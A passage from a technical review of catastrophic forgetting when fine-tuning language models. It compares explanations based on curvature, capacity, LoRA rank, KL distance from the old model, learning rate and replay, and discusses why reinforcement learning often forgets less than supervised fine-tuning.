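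Using a high learning rate in pretraining is a simpler intervention that also tends to produce flatter minima, and both Watts and colleagues and Marek and colleagues found that it reduced later forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained all their models to the same loss on English and then to the same loss on Spanish, so differences in how much the models had learned do not explain their result.

### Where mathematics and question answering collide

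In Ding and colleagues' four-domain model, training on question answering (QA) lowered the mathematics score. To find out why, they tested whether the two domains pull the weights in opposite directions. They measured the cosine between the two domains' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Over the whole model, the cosine stayed close to zero throughout a joint training run. Some individual layers showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement, but the values there were also small.

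The result rules out a strong overall conflict during joint training, but it does not show that the domains are independent, because agreement in some layers can cancel conflict in others. The cosine can also miss damage to the old domain, as the two-weight example shows. The old gradient is zero when new training starts, so it cannot be used to predict the damage that the new gradient will cause.

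Another possibility is that the domains overwrite the same weights. To test this, Ding and colleagues compared each of their four specialists with the original model. Between 77% and 89% of the weights had changed by less than one ten-millionth. They then looked at neurons, defining each as an intermediate unit of a layer together with its incoming and outgoing weights. For each specialist, they took the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most. The overlap between two specialists, calculated as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was below 0.19 for every pair.

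An overlap of 0.19 means the sets share about a third of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.05, so the changes affected the same neurons more often than chance would suggest. Still, most of the heavily changed neurons differed between domains.

The overlap was much larger for the neurons that the domains use. Ding and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they activated on examples from each domain and again took the top 10%. Mathematics and QA had an overlap of 0.515, meaning they shared about two thirds of their most active neurons. Creative writing overlapped less with the other domains, at 0.263 to 0.296. QA training can therefore damage mathematics performance by changing neurons that mathematics relies on, even if mathematics training barely changed them.

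Sharing neurons between domains can also help. Among the neurons that both the code and mathematics specialists had changed heavily, the two sets of changes mostly pointed in the same direction, which fits the large gain in mathematics from training on code. The changes for mathematics and QA were opposed on average in layers 3 to 6 and aligned in layers 14 to 21.

These comparisons leave part of the pattern unexplained. Training on creative writing directly after mathematics left the mathematics score at 67.16, slightly above the specialist's 66.84, as the low overlap between the two domains would suggest. But at the end of the four-domain sequence, the creative writing stage lowered the mathematics score by 2.2 points. The order of the domains also mattered. A model that learned QA first and mathematics second kept a QA score of 63.00, almost the same as the QA specialist's 63.31. Overlap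 and gradient cosine alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because they are the same whichever domain comes first. The curvature formula allows for it, because the damage to each domain depends on how that domain's loss curves along the other domain's update. These results also come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Undoing part of the update

Ding and colleagues' strongest evidence for a local cause is an experiment in which they undid part of the QA training. They scored each neuron based on how active it was in both domains, how much QA training had changed it, and how far that change opposed the earlier change from mathematics training. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before the QA stage, without any further training. A larger version of the experiment also reset parts of the attention layers, which combine information from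 different positions in the text.

| Part of the QA update undone | Share of units | Mathematics score | Share of the drop recovered | Change in QA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Random neurons | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Selected neurons | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Selected neurons and attention units | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| All | 100% | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

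Since nothing else about the model changed, the reset parts of the update must have contributed to the lower mathematics score. They were largely unnecessary for QA, so much of the interference was avoidable. The random comparison used the smaller budget, so it does not show how much of the 57.4% of the drop would have been recovered by resetting a random 9.8% of the units. The source of the remaining 43% is unknown.

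It is less clear that the three-part score identifies the right neurons. Ranking neurons by activity alone recovered the same 20.4%, as long as the number reset in each layer stayed the same. When activity also determined how many to reset in each layer, recovery fell only to 16.6%. Across all the scoring rules tested at the 1.3% budget, the mathematics score ranged from 60.53 to 61.25, too narrow a range for single runs to show which rule is best.

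Ding and colleagues then measured the curvature of the mathematics loss along the part of the QA update that they had undone in the larger version, and compared it with the curvature along parts of the update from randomly chosen units. At the checkpoint just before QA training, the curvature along the undone part was 4.5 times that along a random part with the same number of units in each layer, and 7.4 times that along a random part that matched only the total number of units.

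This fits the prediction that small changes do the most damage in sharply curved directions, but the pattern did not last. After 150 steps of QA training, the ratios had fallen to 1.3 and 2.2. By the end of the QA stage, the curvature along the selected direction was negative, so the mathematics loss no longer formed a valley around the current weights in that direction. The exact formula requires the gradient term and the average curvature along the whole line between the two checkpoints, and Ding and colleagues measured neither. The rollback therefore shows that part of the QA update caused damage, while curvature remains a plausible explanation of why.

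### Running out of capacity

A model can avoid interference only if it has room for both domains. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights could therefore hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, using different mixtures of English and Spanish. Even with both languages in the data from the start, it could not reach a low loss on both, so the best setting of its weights was a compromise, as in the one-weight example.

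They then compared that amount of pretraining with a much smaller one, 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the usual recommendation for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They trained both models further on Spanish, penalizing each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much.

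Two further experiments separated the effect of model size from that of training length. With the size fixed at 6 million weights, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. Among models pretrained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish, but with severe forgetting. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

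These results are consistent with a limit on capacity, though the models may also have missed the target because heavily trained models learn more slowly. The experiment with mixed data is better evidence because it does not depend on the order of training. Marek and colleagues inferred each model's spare capacity from its size and pretraining loss, without measuring how much information it had stored. Most of their models had no more than 46 million weights. When they varied both size and replay in models learning mathematics, replay made much more difference than size, so lack of capacity was not the main cause of forgetting in most of those models either.

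### Heavily pretrained models

The amount of pretraining also affects how larger models respond to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same kind of instruction tuning. Before tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining went on, but after tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a science test. They call this "catastrophic overtraining".

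Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen roughly 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have reached the point where the effect begins. The OLMo-1B comparison is also flawed because the checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch and finished each run with the same learning-rate schedule. With a fixed learning rate in fine-tuning, longer pretraining still led to more forgetting.

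Another experiment suggests that longer pretraining made these models more sensitive to any change in their weights. The researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights instead of fine-tuning them, and the loss rose more the longer the models had been pretrained. A lack of room doesn't explain this result, because noise contains no new knowledge that could compete with the old for space.

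Springer and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified network whose two layers only multiply by matrices. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. A feature of strength $\sigma$ passes through both layers, each of which scales it by about $\sqrt{\sigma}$, so noise in one layer is multiplied by the $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in the other. If the layers have width $m$ and noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ is later added to each weight, learning the feature removes an error of $\sigma^2$ but adds an expected error of about $2m\gamma^2\sigma$. With $m=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the added error is $0.5\sigma$. A feature of strength 2 then removes an error of 4 and adds only 1, but a feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the network's expected error after the noise would be lower if it had not learned the weaker feature.

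The small models showed the same pattern. At first, more pretraining improved performance even after noise was added, because the gains outweighed the added sensitivity. Beyond some point, more pretraining made the noised models worse, and this point came sooner with more noise. Lowering the learning rate in fine-tuning can delay this point, but the model may then learn less of the new domain.

The SAM experiments are also evidence that lack of capacity does not fully explain forgetting. Watts and colleagues compared SAM and ordinary models of the same size, pretrained on the same amount of data. SAM's advantage grew as they increased the data from 12 to 192 billion tokens, and it persisted between models with the same pretraining loss. The ordinary models therefore forgot more than their size and training data required. A model may still become sensitive because it is using nearly all of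 its capacity, which these experiments do not test.

### The rank of a LoRA adapter

In LoRA, "capacity" usually refers to the adapter, the small matrices added to the model. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the update to each weight matrix can have. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) gave adapters of different ranks increasing amounts of material to memorise. Higher-rank adapters could hold more before performance declined, but every rank had a limit.

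A limit on the adapter can create a conflict between the old and new domains that the full model does not have. Suppose training can change the two weights in the earlier example only by equal amounts, so that $x=z$. The sum of the losses is then lowest at $x=z=1/7$, where the old loss is 0.10 and the new loss is 0.26, although the full model can bring both to zero. If training can change only $z$, the model learns the new domain without forgetting the old one. The effect of limiting the trainable directions depends on which directions remain. Marek and colleagues found that a model with 205 million weights learned less mathematics and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

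Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, examined how rank affects forgetting in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model with 9 billion weights. They trained it on questions from US medical licensing exams and tested it on 57 academic subjects. Rank had the strongest effect on forgetting, and chance was a very unlikely explanation ($p < 10^{-35}$). They propose that forgetting is uniform across subjects when the ratio of the rank to a dimension $d$ is below about 1, and that above this it depends on how close a subject is to medicine. *Investigating and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Medical Knowledge Injection* also finds that medical fine-tuning does the most damage to knowledge close to the new material and little to unrelated knowledge.

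Because the experimenters set the rank themselves, the link between rank and forgetting in these runs is causal. Capacity is a much less certain explanation for it, since changing the rank can also change how far the weights move and in which directions, and either could affect forgetting. The proposed threshold comes from one model and one medical dataset, and Narula and colleagues list several validation checks that they have yet to run.

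Other work finds a weaker link between rank and forgetting. *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (2024) lowered the rank from 32 to 16 and 8. The updates became smaller, but their effect on the layers' outputs did not. This effect is only an indirect measure of forgetting, since a change in a layer's output may not make the final answer worse.

Part of the difficulty is that an adapter may not use the rank it has. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured the effective rank, which takes account of how evenly an update spreads over its directions. If $p_i$ is the share of direction $i$ in the total strength of the update, the effective rank is

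$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

An adapter of rank 4 has an effective rank of 4 when its shares are equal, but 1.8 when they are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. In a model with half a billion weights, adapters of rank 896 had an average effective rank of 361, and effective rank as a fraction of rank generally fell as the rank rose.

Sawada and Goyal then added a term to the loss that rewards a more even spread. With the rank still at 896, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text after fine-tuning was 14.7, compared with 19.6 without the term. Perplexity on the new training data was also slightly lower, at 4.5 compared with 4.8. Two adapters with the same rank can therefore cause very different amounts of forgetting, and varying only the rank doesn't separate the effect of the number of directions available from the effect of how training uses them.

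## Distance from the old model, and whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The damage from a change to the weights depends on the curvature of the old loss, which is hard to measure in a large model. It is easier to compare the new model's outputs with the old model's. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the distance between these outputs predicts forgetting and explains why RL forgets less than SFT. They call this idea "RL's Razor".

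The argument that RL forgets less than SFT has three premises. First, a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task diverge from the old model's. Second, many different policies can solve the same task. Third, RL finds a policy close to the old model because it trains on answers the model already gives, while SFT pulls the model towards the example answers even if the old model was unlikely to give them.

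### Comparing the two methods

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right call to an external program). They measured its forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, instruction following and code. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot policy, to pick up a can in simulation, and measured its forgetting on opening and closing drawers.

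For RL on the language model, they used GRPO, which calculates advantages within a group of sampled answers. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the old model. In mathematics and chemistry, SFT used the same questions with correct answers from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method. They then compared each method's best old-task performance at a given level of new-task performance. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

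*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) had already reported a similar contrast. SFT on a series of tasks lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while RL preserved its general abilities. Joint SFT on all the new tasks still lowered the score by 14.3 points, so learning the tasks one at a time was not the main cause of the drop.

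### Predicting forgetting from the new task

To test distance as a predictor, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many runs that trained to completion, so they used a small network that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing. When shown a digit, the network was correct if it answered with any digit of the same parity. After pretraining the network on both tasks, they trained it on parity alone and measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on clothing. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. A second set used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

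The predictor was KL(old‖new), the divergence with the old model as $P$, measured on the parity images. A single quadratic curve related it to forgetting across RL and both kinds of SFT, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The opposite order, KL(new‖old), did almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the fit for KL(old‖new) was weaker, at 0.71.

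Some of this correlation would appear even if distance did not cause forgetting, because longer training and higher learning rates tend to increase both distance and forgetting. Another experiment avoids much of this problem by changing the labels. For each image, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct answers closest to the pretrained network's own and drew SFT labels from it. With these "oracle" labels, SFT forgot less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. So in the toy network, RL's advantage came from the answers it learned to give, and SFT could have the same advantage with the right labels.

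In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the predictor in language models. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two forms of SFT, one using a larger model's correct answers and the other, "self-SFT", using correct answers the model itself gave before training. The table gives KL(old‖new) on the new task and the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

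| Model | New task | SFT | Self-SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instructions | 61.1 / 26.2 | 52.4 / 6.9 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Knowledge | 48.4 / 28.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 796.7 / 25.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instructions | 47.8 / 6.2 | 25.0 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Knowledge | 9.2 / 11.9 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
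| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 846.6 / 29.5 | 896.1 / 19.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

RL had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But the overall correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, or an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a straight line. This $R^2$ is not directly comparable with 0.71, because it pools tasks whose divergences differ by a factor of hundreds. Comparisons within rows are more informative, and in four of the six rows, the kind of SFT with the larger divergence forgot less. Some of those differences are small enough to be noise, but divergence separates RL from SFT much better than it ranks one SFT run against another.

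### The nearest policy that solves the task

The parity task also shows how one correct policy can be closer to the old model than another. Suppose the old network sees an image of an even digit and gives the even answers a total probability of 0.8, of which only 0.1 is for "0". The network can become fully correct by dropping the odd answers and scaling up all the even ones in proportion, which raises "0" to 0.125. It can also become fully correct by answering "0" every time, as the first set of SFT labels teaches.

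Let $p$ be the old policy, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any policy that gives only correct answers. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log p(S) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big),$$

where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the old policy rescaled over the correct answers. The first term is the same for every correct policy. Here it is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The second term is zero if the new policy keeps the old proportions, so rescaling costs 0.22 nats in total. For a policy that always answers "0", the second term is $-\log 0.125 = 2.08$, and the total is 2.30.

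These figures are for KL(new‖old), whereas the predictor uses KL(old‖new). KL(old‖new) is infinite for both policies, because they never give the odd answers that the old network sometimes gave. If each policy instead leaves 1% of its probability on odd answers, KL(old‖new) is 0.43 for the rescaled policy and 3.34 for a policy that answers "0" 98% of the time and gives other even answers 1% of the time. The ranking is the same in both directions in this example, but a proof about one direction does not automatically apply to the other.

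Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to whichever correct policy has the lowest KL(new‖old). At each step, the model samples answers in proportion to its current probabilities, and only the correct ones are rewarded. The average update therefore moves the model towards a rescaled version of its own policy. The proof assumes that the policies belong to a family with a simple mathematical form, which the researchers acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks.

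*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In this analysis, RL preserves the old model's preferences among successful strategies if training includes a very small KL penalty. Without a penalty, the model ends up using only the successful strategies that were most probable at the start. If the likeliest even answer in the parity example had a probability of 0.3, always giving it would put the new model 1.20 nats from the old one. That is closer than always answering "0", but still well above the minimum distance. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiments, so RL may have favoured nearby policies without finding the nearest one.

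Cheng and colleagues also counted the strategies that Qwen3-14B used on 240 questions. In equal-sized samples, the base model averaged 3.24 strategies per question, and the model after RL on mathematics averaged 2.66. The base model therefore had several approaches to choose from, as RL's Razor assumes, but RL reduced that variety.

### The effect of training on the model's own answers

Besides training on the model's own answers, RL differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers and often includes a KL penalty. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a version that learned only from correct answers trained on the model's own outputs, and both forgot little. SFT and SimPO, a method that also learns from wrong answers but takes them from another model, forgot more. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain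 the difference in forgetting.

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't calculate advantages the way GRPO does. REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO but usually forgot about as little. On Countdown, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, and neither algorithm lowered its average score on other tasks.

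Their self-SFT results are harder to reconcile with RL's Razor. Correct answers sampled from the old model follow the rescaled distribution in the parity example, so they should work much like the oracle labels. Yet self-SFT on general knowledge lowered the small Llama model's performance on other tasks by 34.6 points, and its divergence was nearly ten times as large as RL's. This is probably because the model trained twice on a fixed set of at most five answers per question, and so learned those answers instead of the distribution they came from.

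When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and reached comparable or higher accuracy on the new task. Training on the model's own answers seems to help mainly when those answers stay up to date. They do not have to be regenerated at every step, as they are in RL, so this approach takes less compute.

RL's advantage should also shrink on tasks the old model can barely do. If that model answers correctly 1% of the time, the first term in the formula is 4.6 nats, so even the nearest correct policy is far away. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation that used bell curves in place of language models. The RL version kept the old curve intact when the new target was nearby, but began to forget as the target moved farther from it.

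### Five recent tasks on which RL forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies made RL look better than it is by using old or narrow tests. A model may have seen similar material in pretraining, so it has less to learn. They chose five image-based reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on these in that order. The table shows its accuracy with SFT and two RL algorithms, GRPO and GSPO. Backward transfer follows Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition.

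| Method | Navigation, just after learning it | Navigation, at the end | Average, just after learning each task | Average, at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.79 | 5.70 | 62.77 | 40.30 | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 46.14 | 15.26 | 59.34 | 48.46 | −13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 53.86 | 32.72 | 58.67 | 52.15 | −8.2 |
| GSPO | 85.85 | 43.20 | 70.07 | 55.93 | −17.7 |

RL does not prevent forgetting. With GRPO, navigation accuracy fell from 46.14% to 11.03% during the next task alone. The model also lost general abilities, with its average on 11 other benchmarks falling from 59.50 to 53.09 with GRPO and to 44.89 with SFT. Still, the model forgot about half as much with GRPO as with SFT, and RL also caused less forgetting in the versions with 2 and 8 billion weights. The comparison is not entirely fair to SFT, because SFT trained the model on bare answers while RL let it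 reason before answering. Part of the loss with SFT may therefore come from a change in answer format.

These results fit the 8.8-point fall in mathematics in Ding and colleagues' four-domain sequence, which also used RL. In both cases the model lost skills it had just learned, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues mostly tested abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Recently learned skills may be easier to lose, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

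Luo and colleagues found that a KL penalty on new-task data reduced forgetting from 13.6 to 8.2 points in their 4-billion-weight model, with little loss of learning. In the 2-billion-weight model it reduced forgetting from 14.5 to 8.1 points, but the model learned so much less that its final average was lower. These results are more favourable to the penalty than their conclusion that it does not reliably prevent forgetting. They also describe RL's Razor as a claim about the KL penalty in GRPO, but Shenfeld and colleagues' main experiments did not use one, so a penalty's failure to help is not a direct test of RL's Razor.

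### Measuring distance on the old task

The more fundamental objection from Luo and colleagues is that new-task data is the wrong place to measure distance. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, and a model could in principle change its answers there while leaving its new-task answers almost as they were. For divergence on the old task, they prove a limit on forgetting:

$$|J_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

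Here $J_{\text{old}}$ is the average reward on the old task, $\tilde\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi$ is the new one. $B$ is the range of possible rewards and $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar D$ is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on the old policy's answers to old-task questions.

The proof begins with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. The average reward cannot change by more than $B$ times this distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, or $H\bar D$ on average.

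With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 per token, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 100 points, which excludes no possible drop. A very small divergence on the old task therefore rules out serious forgetting, but forgetting may still be minor when the divergence is larger.

The old-task divergence is also closely related to curvature. For a small weight change $d$, it is approximately $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the old policy's outputs are to changes in each direction. The new-task divergence has the same form, with the matrix computed from new-task inputs. The new-task divergence should therefore predict forgetting well if both tasks are sensitive to the same directions. Peng and colleagues found that new training tends to move weights in the old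 task's most sensitive directions, which makes this plausible, though not guaranteed.

Cheng and colleagues' model of strategies shows how the new-task measure can fail. Suppose the old model uses three strategies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two work on the training problems. RL with a tiny KL penalty drops the third and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. KL(new‖old) is then only 0.22 nats, the lowest value possible for a model that solves the new task. But if the change carries over to an old domain that requires the third strategy, the model fails there completely. In their experiments, RL on the same mathematics problems made both Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B better at mathematics, but in many other domains one model's score rose while the other's fell.

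Measuring divergence on the old task requires old-task questions, which replay can supply. Luo and colleagues instead approximated this divergence from changes in the weights. Their method, which doesn't use replay, reduced both old-task divergence and forgetting. This supports their choice of measure, although the method could also have reduced forgetting in other ways.

One result suggests that even divergence on old tasks can be a misleading guide to forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on chemistry questions with SFT and then continued with RL. The RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs on old tasks had diverged further from the original. A model with larger divergence therefore need not forget more, which is consistent with the limit that Luo and colleagues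 proved, because that limit allows a large divergence without forgetting.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose that RL preserves more of the model's internal circuits. For each model, they identified a circuit made up of the attention heads (parts of the attention layers) that most affected its answers. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, of which the RL model's circuit kept about 68% and the SFT model's about 52%. But they found these circuits using chemistry questions, so the overlap does not directly measure what happened to the old abilities. RL also started from the SFT model, so it may have repaired damage as well as avoided it. Because the study covered only one model, the results give reason to doubt that divergence causes forgetting but do not establish that circuit changes do.

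### Smaller steps

A simpler explanation is that SFT causes more forgetting because researchers often run it with too high a learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a lower learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities, though it did not always eliminate it, and gave similar performance on the new domain.

The strongest evidence comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which revisited experiments from earlier studies. In one, Chen and colleagues had trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge and reported their most severe forgetting with SFT, a drop of 38.5 points on other tasks. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with a Qwen model, gentler training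 settings lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 points, or about one question on the 97-question test, but kept scores on old abilities 9.27 points higher.

The smaller batches matter because a model needs more updates when each one is smaller. With 12,000 examples, reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 would raise the number of updates per pass from about 94 to 750. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues had less success with a low learning rate. Their self-SFT runs at a tenth of the usual rate forgot less but never reached the same new-task accuracy, even with ten passes instead of two.

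Other comparisons between SFT and RL have a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT, 50 times the 0.000001 they used for RL. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the SFT version that forgot had 15 times the learning rate of the RL version, and at RL's rate SFT failed to learn the new target in the time allowed. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods in their language models, so unequal rates alone cannot explain their result, but they tried no SFT rate below 0.00001. Their robot experiment is less open to this objection because both methods used the same range, which went down to 0.000001.

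Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, explain why the best step size depends on the data. Under certain smoothness conditions, they prove that the rise in old loss from one SFT step satisfies

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The change in any old answer's log-probability depends on how far the weights move, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{L}$, because a large gradient requires a large gap between the model's predictions and the correct answers, and such a gap implies a high loss.

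To keep the main term constant, they use a schedule called FINCH, which makes the learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. They tested FINCH by teaching models facts about invented authors.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on four old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
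| Qwen3-4B | Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard SFT | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Small fixed learning rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | FINCH | 84.3 | −1.2 |

A small fixed learning rate reduced forgetting but, unlike in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, kept the models from learning the new facts well. Invented facts may be harder to learn with small steps because the old model gives them very low probabilities. The choice of settings may also have contributed, since Prashant and colleagues selected the settings for standard SFT by new-task accuracy alone. A slightly less accurate version might have forgotten much less. Still, FINCH preserved old abilities without using old data or the model's own answers.

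The formula also suggests a link between step size and on-policy data. A model usually gives its own answers fairly high probabilities, so they have a low loss and tend to produce small updates. Another model's answers may contain many tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probabilities, which produce large updates. Training on the model's own answers may thus limit step size automatically, while SFT on outside answers needs a more careful choice of learning rate. The proof covers only SFT, so this remains a hypothesis about RL.

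There may be better ways to stay close to the old model than taking small steps. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) adds a moving anchor to SFT to control how far the model's outputs shift. The method kept more general ability than Low-SFT, a gentler baseline, while performing comparably on the new domain.

### An experiment to decide between the explanations

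The two camps agree that SFT often causes more forgetting than RL in practice, but they disagree about whether the cause is training on answers the model didn't generate. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues argue that on-policy data keeps a model near its starting point or protects its old abilities in some related way. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT can do the same with suitable settings, and that earlier studies attributed to SFT itself a weakness that came from poorly chosen settings.

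Joshi and colleagues chose training settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. With settings chosen this way, SFT was competitive with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method in which the model answers a question and then learns from a copy of itself that has seen an example solution. SDFT was less sensitive to the settings, but it too could forget a lot when they were chosen for new-task performance alone. For GRPO, they used only one reconstruction of Chen and colleagues' settings, without a similar search, so better-tuned RL might still have an advantage.

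A decisive experiment would tune SFT and RL equally thoroughly, use the same questions and answer format for both, and repeat the runs enough times to measure noise. It should include tasks the old model can barely do, like those on which Luo and colleagues found severe forgetting, and it should train on several tasks in sequence. It should also test SFT both on outside answers and on answers the current model generates, each at a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes.

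If SFT on outside answers then retained old abilities as well as RL at every level of new-task performance, on-policy data would not be necessary for retention, though it might still make training easier to tune. If a gap remained, the researchers could compare SFT and RL models with the same new-task performance and the same divergence from the old model on the new task. RL's Razor predicts that these models would forget equally. If RL still forgot less, something other than divergence on the new task must be protecting the old abilities. Repeating the comparison with divergence measured on old tasks would then test the alternative Luo and colleagues propose.

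## Replay: mixing old data into the new training

With replay, a model trains on the combined loss $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the new domain and the old one. This allowed a small transformer trained by Marek and colleagues to still perform all four of its number tasks.

A developer can also set the balance by choosing how much old data to mix in. If old examples make up a share $p$ of the data and every example counts equally, the average loss is $(1-p)L_{\text{new}} + p L_{\text{replay}}$. Apart from its overall scale, this is the same objective with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A 1% share of old data corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, and a 50% share to a $\lambda$ of 1.

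### How replay lowers the old loss

Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the combined loss moves the weights by $-\eta(g_{\text{new}} + \lambda g_{\text{old}})$. If the step is small, the old loss changes by

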